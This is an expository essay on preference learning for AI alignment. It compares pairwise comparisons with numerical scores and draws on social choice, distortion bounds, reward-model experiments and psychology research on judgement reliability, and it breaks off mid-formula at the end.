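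Even with a common unit, pooled comparisons can hide which option has the higher total value. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Nine in ten prefer Lisbon by 0.2 units and choose it 55% of the time, while one in ten prefers Vienna by 2.94 units and chooses Lisbon only 5% of the time. Lisbon wins 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5% = 50% of comparisons. It would also win 50% if nobody cared where they went, yet in the first population the average person is about 0.11 units better off in Vienna. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such pairs of populations exist unless the chance of choosing an option rises in a straight line with how much a person prefers it. In the Bradley–Terry model, that chance follows a curve.

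What a model learns from a mixed population is closer to a *Borda count*, the chance that a random person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader who value summaries of different lengths:

| Length | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
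|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they beat both short and long ones slightly more than half the time. Types A and C choose medium over short 73% of the time and type B 5% of the time, for a mean of 50.3%. Type B's strong dislike has little effect on the mean because a choice frequency can't fall below zero. Training on these comparisons therefore favours medium summaries, even though no type strongly wants them.

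The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types disagree about two answers, and raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the mix of alternatives changes what the model is estimating. They found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider buying an electric car, although they had to use a model to infer the strength of preferences from the responses.

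### How much welfare comparisons can lose

These examples show that comparisons can lead to a worse choice, but not how much worse. *Distortion* measures the possible damage. It is the highest average utility any choice could achieve, divided by the average utility of the choice made, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people may end up with half the average utility they could have had.

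Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea of distortion in 2006 to study voting. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), if voters report their rankings without error and nothing limits their utilities, every rule without a random element has unlimited distortion, and with many voters the best random rule ignores the votes and picks a winner by a fair draw.

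Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the measure to AI systems that learn from comparisons. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency β: someone who prefers one option by d chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(-βd)). They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

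(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β))/(1 - exp(-β))

Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice this amount when voters' rankings contain the same kind of noise. The table shows values calculated from both formulas.

| Consistency (β) | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.2 | Least possible distortion | Upper limit for the Borda count |
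|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently. When people waver between nearly equal options and choose firmly when the gap is large, their inconsistency reveals how strongly they prefer one option to another. If they are perfectly consistent, a preference of 0.01 and a preference of 0.9 produce the same answers. Higher reliability, the main selling point of comparative judgement, therefore makes comparisons a poorer guide to the total when people disagree.

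These distortion figures depend on where zero is set, because distortion is a ratio. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give a distortion of 2, but if everyone's utilities were 0.5 higher, the same gap would give 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. The figures also describe the worst possible populations, and distortion in real ones may be much lower.

Distortion also depends on the training method. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for the minimax equilibrium instead of a score for each answer, so it can also handle majorities that form cycles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse in their analysis. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they usually do.

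*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to produce. Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one by Gölz and colleagues. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution and the method caps the learned scores, the method's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but it doesn't remove the loss that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable.

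Asking each person more than one question can recover some of the missing information. Suppose half of a group strongly prefers Lisbon and the other half Vienna. One comparison per person gives an even split, just as it would if nobody cared. But if each person answers twice, people with strong preferences will repeat their choice, while indifferent people will often switch. Shirali and colleagues show that a second comparison from the same person is enough for a useful, though approximate, correction to training. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three options, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a simple enough structure. They add that the time people take to answer can also indicate how much they care.

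A planner can also avoid part of the problem by giving different people different things. If half of all users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite values, any single answer yields an average of 0.5, while giving each user their preferred answer yields 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per user and protects many overlapping groups at once. It was tested on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but a choice among four coffees is unlikely to harm anyone badly. The ten friends can't use this solution if they want to travel together, so the assistant still has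 to find out how much the tenth friend's knee hurts.

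## The case that comparison only moves the prediction problem

Even if a planner needs only comparisons, something has to supply them. If the assistant asks the traveller which of three trips she prefers, she does the work herself. If it books one without asking, it has to predict what she would have said, and predicting what people want is the problem that comparison was meant to make easier. A critic can turn this into an argument with four steps:

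1. She can't judge every pair of options herself, so a comparator has to predict her answers.
2. Nobody knows in advance which pairs the planner will meet, so the comparator must be able to answer for any pair.
3. If its answers are complete and transitive, they amount to a ranking of all the options. If they are probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model, they also fix the differences between scores.
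4. A system that contains such a ranking is a model of her preferences under another name, so building it is as hard as building a model of her preferences.

### From answers to a ranking

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a person's preferences as her answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options, it asks whether she prefers the first, prefers the second or finds them equally good. A comparator that can give her answer for any pair can fill in the whole questionnaire.

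The ordinal representation theorem turns the completed questionnaire into numbers. Let S be a finite or countable set of options, where countable means that one could write the options in a list, even an endless one. Let A ≽ B mean that she likes A at least as much as B. The theorem states that ≽ is complete and transitive if and only if some function u gives each option a number such that, for all A and B in S,

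u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the numbers exist for a finite set by constructing them. They give 1 to the options she likes least, remove those, give 2 to the worst of the rest, and continue until none are left. For an infinite list, one can take the options in order and give each a number between those of its nearest neighbours so far, or the same number as an option she likes equally. This always works because there is another number between any two. Any plan that an assistant can write down is a finite piece of text, and all finite pieces of text can be listed, so the theorem covers every such plan.

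Bradley–Terry probabilities also fix the distances between scores, so the probabilities for different pairs must be consistent with each other. A comparator that gives Lisbon a 73% chance against Vienna and Vienna an 82% chance against the cottage must give Lisbon about 92% against the cottage. If it gave 60% instead, it would still rank the trips in the same order, but no set of scores would produce all three probabilities.

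Developers rarely need the theorem to find the ranking, because the usual comparator already scores each option separately. Lambert explains that developers often build this comparator by adding a small output layer to a language model.

People's answers often don't meet the theorem's conditions. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers 36 questions about nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Of about 1,300 sets of answers, only 15% were fully transitive, and the median respondent broke transitivity in 6 of the 84 groups of three. A quarter of respondents did so in a group where two of the options were the same weekend in Paris with its details listed in a different order. A comparator that predicted these answers perfectly wouldn't contain a ranking, so the third step of the argument would fail. This doesn't help the case for comparison much, since learning people's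 slips as well as their preferences is harder than learning their preferences alone.

Completeness can fail too, for instance when she is torn between seeing her sister in Vienna and getting some sun in Lisbon. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system doesn't need to rank everything in a single order, and that developers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. A holiday planner could be one such tool.

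### Only some pairs come up

People can't judge every pair. Nine packages make 36 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But the assistant won't face most of these choices. It may have to choose between Lisbon and Vienna in October, but never between Lisbon in October and a cottage the following May if she can take both. If it makes 1,000 decisions with eight options each, the 8,000 options form almost 32 million pairs. Only 28,000 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, contain two options from the same decision.

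The representation theorem then applies to each decision separately. It gives 1,000 rankings of eight options instead of one ranking of 8,000, and the numbers in one ranking are unrelated to those in another. The comparator therefore doesn't have to learn the context offset, and the prediction problem is smaller to that extent.

The count of pairs exaggerates the saving, though, because a trained comparator learns general facts about her, such as that she sleeps badly on trains or hates crowds, and applies them to new options. Since nobody knows which 28,000 pairs will come up, the comparator has to learn most of what makes one trip better for her than another, and a model that scored trips would have to learn the same things.

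The offset also isn't always safe to ignore. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, studies systems that learn from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The standard method gives each step in a clip a reward and assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which clip wins if both have the same number of steps, but it can change which plan is best when plans differ in length. In one of the paper's examples, a system loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step's reward means the system gains 1 point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

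An assistant that learned from one-hour clips of travel would have the same trouble. It couldn't tell from the comparisons whether to hurry her home or keep her on trains forever. Knox and colleagues report that the standard method performed catastrophically in tasks like this until they added a stopgap. The offset is harmless when a planner compares complete plans for the same occasion, but it can matter a great deal when the planner adds up values learned from fragments.

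### Equal information and unequal errors

The last step of the argument infers how hard a comparator is to build from what it contains. The theorem doesn't support this inference, because it proves that the numbers exist, not how often a model will get them wrong. Two models can each rank the same eight trips, with one making half as many mistakes as the other. This is why Lee and colleagues' two ways of fitting a model to the same scores had different error rates.

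*GenArena* (2026) tested this directly with AI judges of images, image edits and videos. The same models agreed with people's choices more often when they picked the better of two items than when they scored one item at a time. On image edits, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters that compared pairs beat a specialised 72-billion-parameter model that gave scores. Switching to comparisons didn't give the general-purpose model any new knowledge of what people like, so the model must have made better use of the knowledge it had.

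This is good evidence against the claim that comparing is just scoring. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a planner has to choose between plans whose results don't exist yet, whereas a judge of finished pictures can see everything it is judging.

### Two plans need two forecasts

To predict whether a traveller would rather spend a week in Lisbon or Vienna, a comparator must first predict what each week would be like, including whether her flight would leave on time, whether the flat would be quiet, and whether her sister in Vienna would be free. Comparing the two forecasts cancels only the errors that affect both equally.

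How much forecasting she or the assistant can avoid depends on how much the plans have in common. If both plans put her on the same flight and differ only in the hotel, a comparator can ignore the flight, the weather and the food in Lisbon. If the choice is between asking her employer for an extra week's leave and staying at work, there is almost nothing it can ignore. Comparing those plans takes two long forecasts about how her employer would react and what she would do with the time, whereas scoring one of them takes only one.

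### What a choice reveals

Even if all the forecasts are right and she answers every question, the assistant still has to infer her values from her answers. Knox and colleagues show that the same answers can support different conclusions.

Suppose the assistant shows her two clips of the first hour of a journey. In one, she sits in a pleasant station café and misses her train. In the other, she stands on the crowded train as it leaves. The table gives each clip's value to her in made-up points.

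| | Café | Crowded train |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment during the hour | 2 | -1 |
| Best that can still follow | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

*Regret* here is the best total available at the start (10) minus the total still possible after the clip. If she judges the clips by enjoyment during the hour, the café wins by 3 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 5% chance that she picks the train. If she judges by regret, the train wins by 4 points, and the chance that she picks it is 98%.

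Suppose she picks the train. A model that assumes people judge by summed reward will infer that she enjoys standing on crowded trains more than sitting in cafés, while one that assumes they judge by regret can infer that she wants to get to Vienna. Both models can predict this choice correctly, but using them to plan her holidays would produce very different plans.

Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They first taught people what everything in the game was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew which values lay behind the choices. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model's predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in training, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These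 scores are roughly equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but neither predicted them well.

The assumption mattered most when data were scarce. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model when they had about 18 to 90 choices to learn from, but both always did with 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than random driving.

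A planner can sometimes avoid this ambiguity, because the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. It is therefore safer to ask her to compare whole holidays than individual hours, but whole holidays are harder for her to imagine and for the assistant to forecast.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a more general argument about interpretation in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*. He was responding to fellow researcher Rohin Shah, who suggested that an AI system needn't work out human values for itself. In Shah's view, a well-motivated system can explain the options and their consequences and ask people what they prefer. If their answers depend on how the question is phrased, it can ask which phrasing they would like it to use.

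Armstrong replies that the system must still translate people's answers into values. To do this it needs a theory of mind, an account of how what people say and choose relates to what they want, and he argues that it can't get one merely by observing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a related 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out that a person is systematically choosing the opposite of what she wants. If the traveller always picks Lisbon, she may want Lisbon, or she may want Vienna and choose badly. We find the second explanation absurd because of what we already know about people.

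The system also has to identify which questions are worth asking. In Armstrong's example, a robot must decide whether to ask permission to move six centimetres to the right. The question is usually pointless, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The robot can tell these cases apart if it has learned that people care about cats. Armstrong concludes that asking for feedback works best for a system that is already well aligned, and that aligning a system that well takes more knowledge of human values than people usually assume.

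One reply to Armstrong's post was that one person, Alice, could help another, Bob, without having worked out all of his values. She could even help an alien, as long as she first learned how its mind worked and was very careful until then. Armstrong doubted that she could help a sufficiently strange alien, because she would read human assumptions into its behaviour. The reply seems reasonable for an assistant that serves people, but it still requires the helper to learn how the other mind works. The assistant has to do this whether it collects comparisons or scores, since a score of 72 for Lisbon needs as much interpretation as a choice of Lisbon over Vienna. Armstrong's argument therefore counts against the idea that comparison replaces a model of the person, but it gives no reason to collect scores instead.

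### Carrying over to new situations

A comparator trained on choices between holidays may later have to choose between dentists. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a learned reward represents whatever the judges were responding to in the options they saw, which may not be what matters elsewhere. Several recent experiments have tested how well models perform on new material, most by comparing *scalar models*, which score each option separately, with *pairwise models*, which read two options together and pick one.

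Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained scalar and pairwise models on the same human comparisons of language-model answers, using sets of 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. The scalar model was more accurate on 1,000 test comparisons from the same collection, but the pairwise model was more accurate on 3,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network that only maps an answer to a number overfits easily, whereas reading two answers and an instruction is a harder, more varied task that forces the model to generalise. They call this result preliminary.

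Their own system is a pairwise model trained first to generate pairs of answers, with no information about which is better, and then on human choices. On RewardBench it beat an ordinary scalar model by 11.0 percentage points and an ordinary pairwise model by 5.1, so the ordinary pairwise model beat the scalar one by 5.9.

To score a single answer, Wang and colleagues have the pairwise model compare it with a reference answer in both orders, then average the probabilities that it wins. This supports the critic's claim that a comparator contains a scale, since comparing answers with a fixed reference answer is enough to score them. But the extra accuracy on new material supports the defender's claim that some ways of building the scale produce fewer errors.

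Other results are mixed. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), a pairwise model beat a scalar one on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the two were about equal on RewardBench, where Wang and colleagues found a clear difference. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) used each kind of model to train a generator of driving videos on five unusual situations, including a car spinning in place and a car rolling over. The pairwise model led to more realistic vehicles, while the scalar one brought little improvement and sometimes led the generator to exploit flaws in the scoring. The researchers judged this by looking at the videos and reported no measurements.

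The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether 24 models could adapt to what different users want. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then, for each answer, a request that it suited better than the other three did. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suited a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suited a safety workshop for teenagers. On pairs of answers, a scalar model did best, preferring the right answer 70% of the time. When choosing among all four, no model was right more than 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The lower figure is more relevant to a planner, which has to pick from a whole list.

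But the leading scalar models had been trained to predict preferences, while some of their competitors were general-purpose models that had only been instructed to act as judges. Comparison again helped one of these general-purpose models, which got 44% of pairs right when it rated each answer alone and 58% when it judged the answers as a list. The 44% is below chance, perhaps because Zhou and Li count ties as mistakes and a judge that rates answers separately often gives two of them the same score. Training on preferences therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a model compares or scores.

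*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether skill at judging single items carries over to comparing them. The judges had been trained only on questions about single images, such as whether an image was safe, and then had to choose between two images. A judge trained to imitate correct answers struggled with the new format. One trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the answer right, chose correctly 82% of the time on safety and 61% on how well an image matched its description. If judging one item and comparing two were the same skill, the change of format shouldn't have caused problems for either judge.

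None of these experiments tests a model trained on comparisons against one trained on scores in situations new to both. Wang and colleagues' scalar and pairwise models, for instance, both learned from comparisons. To find out whether comparison shrinks the prediction problem, researchers could show the same sets of plans to two similar groups, ask one for scores and the other for comparisons, and give both the same amount of time. They could then train the same kind of model on each set of answers and have both models choose from new lists, first of holidays and then of options unlike holidays, such as medical treatments or jobs.

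The test should measure how much worse off people are with each model's choices than with the best option on the list. If the model trained on comparisons loses less value for the same hours of human work, and still does so on the unfamiliar lists, then comparison has made the prediction problem easier. If it needs as many hours to do equally well, or does better only on holidays, then comparison has mostly moved the problem.

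## Whether people judge pairs more reliably than single items

Researchers have already run the first half of that test by asking some people to score items and others to compare them. The items, such as circles, piano notes and advertising taglines, were much simpler than plans. Comparing isn't obviously more reliable, since it takes two uncertain impressions instead of one.

### Thurstone's law

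*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, set out the classic theory of comparative judgements. Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. Lisbon might seem wonderful to the traveller one evening and merely pleasant the next. When she compares Lisbon with Vienna, she gets one impression of each and picks the better one. If the two curves overlap, she will sometimes pick Vienna even though Lisbon's typical value is higher, and how often she does so shows how far apart the two typical values are. The same reasoning works for a group of people who each choose once.

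The law states that

S(A) - S(B) = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² - 2cσ(A)σ(B))

Here S is an item's typical value, σ is the standard deviation of its impressions, and c is the correlation between the two impressions. z is the share of choices that went to A, converted into a distance on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.71 for 76% and 1 for 84%.

Suppose all three trips have the same σ, their impressions are uncorrelated, and σ is the unit of measurement. The square root is then √2, or about 1.41. If she picks Lisbon over Vienna 76% of the time, the distance between them is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. If she picks Vienna over the cottage 86% of the time, the distance between those two is 1.5. Lisbon should therefore lie 2.5 above the cottage, and she should pick it over the cottage 96% of the time. If she picked it only 70% of the time, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. The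 Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic one and makes similar predictions.

The law does not imply that comparing is more reliable than scoring. Comparing can be more reliable only if the two impressions share much of their error, or if scoring adds errors of its own. Scoring might well add some, because a scorer also has to turn her impression into a number.

### Telling tones apart and naming them

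Experiments on perception suggest that the hard part of judging a single item is assigning it a number. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed studies in which people heard one tone at a time and identified it by its number in a set. They never confused tones in sets of two or three, but often did in sets of five or more. However large the set, their answers conveyed at most about as much information as identifying six tones without error. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for the saltiness of water.

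People do far better when they hear two tones in a row and only have to say which is higher. A practised listener can detect a difference of roughly 1% over most of the range from 100 to 8,000 hertz, which contains about 440 steps of that size.

Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps people name them. Miller pointed out that someone who can name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another can't reliably name all ten when they are mixed. Each tone is still as easy to tell from its neighbours, so the difficulty must come from the longer list of labels.

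Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed an explanation in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). In their model, people compare each new tone with the previous one and adjust the previous answer, keeping no lasting memory of how each tone sounds. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, they say 6. Their error in converting the difference into steps grows with the range of possible answers, so adding tones or spreading them out doesn't help. The model also explains why people's answers depend on the preceding tones, which would be surprising if they judged each tone on its own.

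If the traveller scores trips this way, she gets her 72 for Lisbon by comparing it with the last trip she scored and adjusting that trip's score. Listeners in these experiments usually learned the right answer after each tone, but nobody can tell her the right score for a holiday, so a mistake in one score can carry over into the next.

Holidays, though, vary in many respects, which makes them easier to tell apart. Miller also described an experiment with tones that varied in six respects at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds. People also recognise thousands of faces. The traveller can easily tell her trips apart, but to score them she has to place them all on one scale from bad to good, and people did worst with a single scale. The perception experiments make it plausible that she would find comparing easier, but they don't show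 how much easier.

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah and colleagues measured the difference directly in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person to a scoring or comparing version of the task. In one task, scorers estimated the ages of ten people in photographs, while comparers saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, counting a tie as half an error.

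Five tasks had correct answers. The other two asked for opinions about advertising taglines and about how well images matched a search for "Internet", so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. Random answers would produce an error or disagreement rate of 50% in every task.

The experiments appeared first in 2014 and again in a longer paper, which Shah and colleagues published in a journal in 2016. Some of the numbers changed:

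| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2016 | Scoring, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

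Both papers report identical error rates for comparing in the five tasks with correct answers, so they appear to describe the same experiments. The 2014 figures favour comparing in every task, with the largest gap, 29 points, for distances. In the journal version, that gap is 3 points and scoring does slightly better on taglines. The later figures are safer to use, and they suggest that the 29-point gap was a mistake.

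Even the later gaps are uncertain. If we treat every answer as independent, only the gaps for circles and piano notes are more than twice their standard error. Both of those tasks are purely perceptual, like judging Miller's tones. The tagline task, which is the closest to choosing a holiday, shows no advantage for comparing.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles. They tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores came from the same distribution by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and measuring the difference between them each time. A difference as large as the real one would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This is further evidence that people don't compare by subtracting private scores.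 It doesn't show that comparing is more accurate, since seeing two items together may also change what people pay attention to.

In these experiments, people who compared items finished faster than people who scored them, but they also gave about half as many answers. In the journal version, the median person took 31 seconds to compare the ages and 70 seconds to estimate them, and comparing was quicker in all seven tasks. Rastogi and colleagues counted 3,688 comparisons, direct or derived, from tasks with 74 items in total and 100 people each. That is about 37 per person, or one for every two items. Ten photographs therefore needed ten estimates but only five comparisons, at about seven seconds per estimate and six per comparison. For taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a score about 34. A single pass also compares each item with only one other, which is too little to rank the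 list.

### When a less informative answer wins

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the asker already knows that she will pick Lisbon nine times out of ten, her answer yields less than half a bit. A score out of 100 could in principle carry 6.6 bits. Miller's figure of 2.5 bits suggests that people convey far less than that, but still more than a comparison can.

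Comparisons can make up for this by being less noisy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* works out how much less noisy they must be when people give n answers, spread evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is

σₛ² × d/n

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. With comparisons, the error in the worst case lies between two limits:

k₁ × σ² × d/n and k₂ × σ² × d/n

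Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the ratio of that noise to the spread of the items' values. Both methods improve at the same rate as people give more answers, so collecting more data doesn't change which is better. Comparing is certain to have the lower worst-case error if k₂σ² < σₛ², and scoring is certain to have the lower one if k₁σ² > σₛ².

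The limits are too far apart to help much in practice. In the 2014 version, k₂ is always at least 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy as comparisons. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

In a long list of items that are nearly equal in value, comparing two items gives 2/π (about 64%) of the information that a direct numerical measurement of their gap would give with the same noise. Comparing therefore gives better estimates per answer if its noise variance is less than about 64% of the noise variance from subtracting two separate scores. By the earlier formula for shared errors, this requires a correlation above about 0.36 between the errors in two impressions formed side by side, if each impression is as noisy as a separate score.

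The error rates in the journal version allow a rough check. If all the pairs in a task are about equally far apart, Thurstone's law converts each error rate into an amount of noise. For circles, the variance of comparisons is then 38% of the variance of subtracted scores. The figure is 43% for piano notes, 64% for spelling mistakes, 72% for ages and 78% for distances. Comparing is therefore better for circles and notes, equally good for spelling, and worse for ages and distances, even though it had the lower error rate in all five tasks.

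Shah and colleagues also tested small groups. They repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated each item's value from each group's answers. The squared error was 0.36 for comparing and 0.35 for scoring on spelling, and 0.44 for comparing and 0.51 for scoring on piano notes, both in line with the rough check. On distances, comparing did much better, with an error of 0.17 against 0.33 for scoring. However, the scorers' combined distance estimates put only about 54% of the city pairs in the right order, while individual scorers got 80% of consecutive pairs right. Five people together should do better than one, so these two percentages are hard to reconcile and the distance result deserves little weight.

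Comparing put the items in a better order in all three tasks, including spelling. This counts in favour of comparison, because order matters more than squared error for a planner that only needs the best option.

### Comparative judgement in education

Teachers and examiners have used comparison on a much larger scale, and on material closer in complexity to a plan. In *comparative judgement*, they look at pairs of students' work and choose the better piece in each. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their choices then gives each piece a score. The method is popular for assessing qualities that are hard to capture in a mark scheme, such as how well a student understands a concept.

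Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original choices from 101 sessions, about three quarters of them in education. They calculated two measures of reliability for each. *Scale separation reliability* estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores is real:

(V - E)/V

V is the variance of the scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. If V is 4 and E is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. *Split-halves reliability* is a more direct measure. It divides the judges into two random groups, fits the model to each group's choices and correlates the two sets of scores.

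The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Split halves gives a lower figure partly because each group makes only half the choices. A standard correction for this, 2r/(1 + r), raises 0.79 to 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues found that the correction brought the two measures closer together, although it was derived for tests made up of separate questions.

Researchers dispute some of the higher figures because of how the sessions chose their pairs. In some sessions, an adaptive algorithm uses earlier results to choose each new pair, usually matching pieces with similar scores. If an essay wins its first comparisons by luck, the algorithm then mostly pairs it with other early winners, and seldom with the weaker essays that could show its score is too high. The scores spread out too far, which increases V and makes them look more reliable than they are. Among sessions with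 fewer than 52 comparisons per piece, scale separation reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Kinnear and colleagues therefore left adaptive sessions out of most of their analysis.

The formula can also hide disagreement between judges. In one session with nine novice judges, scale separation reliability was 0.76, above the usual minimum of 0.7, but split-halves reliability was 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues still consider scale separation an adequate measure in most cases, provided researchers require at least 0.8.

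Reaching these levels takes many comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments found that a reliability of 0.7 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.9 required 26 to 37. Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 20 comparisons per piece. For 100 essays, that means at least 1,000 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays.

A teacher who marks 100 essays once each makes 100 judgements, so comparing the reliability of her marks with that of scores based on 1,000 comparisons would be unfair. If a single mark has reliability r, the average of k independent marks has reliability kr/(1 + (k - 1)r). Twenty marks per essay would reach 0.91 even if a single mark had a reliability of only 0.35. High reliability shows that comparative judgement works, but on its own it doesn't show that comparing is better than marking.

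Most of this evidence also comes from people judging quality, on which experts can largely agree. Scale separation reliability was below 0.8 in three sessions where members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, even with more than 100 comparisons per sample. People like different things, and for an assistant that serves one traveller, such disagreement isn't an error. The assistant needs evidence of whether she would make the same choice next week, which neither measure is designed to provide.

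In a 2022 article, Kate Tremain Kelly, Mary Richardson and Talia Isaacs criticise two common justifications for comparative judgement: that people are better at comparing items than at judging them one at a time, and that the method combines the views of experts. They argue that its advocates treat the psychology behind the first claim superficially, and that using expert judges doesn't by itself make the results valid.

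Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they had never assumed the method was valid and had spent years testing it. In their studies, scores from comparisons correlated positively, and often highly, with marks from mark schemes. They also addressed a concern that non-experts sometimes produce much the same results as experts. When postgraduates who had stopped studying mathematics at 16 compared mathematical work, their judgements were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of mathematicians, so judges still need to know the subject when making comparisons.

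The reply answers the charge that nobody had tested the method's validity well, but it gives less support to the claim that people are better at comparing. A high correlation with marks shows that both methods measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show that one does so with less error. Jones and Inglis note that several traditional tests performed poorly while comparative judgement was highly reliable, but those tests set students different questions, so the contrast isn't simply between two ways of judging the same work.

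Testing rating and comparison on the same complex items would give stronger evidence, and the results so far are mixed. For example, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2018 that people were about equally consistent whether they rated translations or compared them.

### What badly calibrated scores still reveal

Scores can carry information beyond their order even when people use scales very differently, as Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah, the lead author of the seven-task study, showed in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018). This counters another argument for comparison, that such differences leave only the order meaningful.

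Wang and Shah's simplest case has two items and two raters. Each rater scores one item between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides who scores which. Each rater may distort the scale in any way, as long as she would give the better item a higher score if she saw both. Because each rater gives only one score, neither rater ranks the items, and someone who ignores the numbers can only guess. Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing either, since a generous rater may have scored the worse item. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every possible pair of raters.

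Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores:

P(choose the higher-scoring item) = (1 + gap)/2

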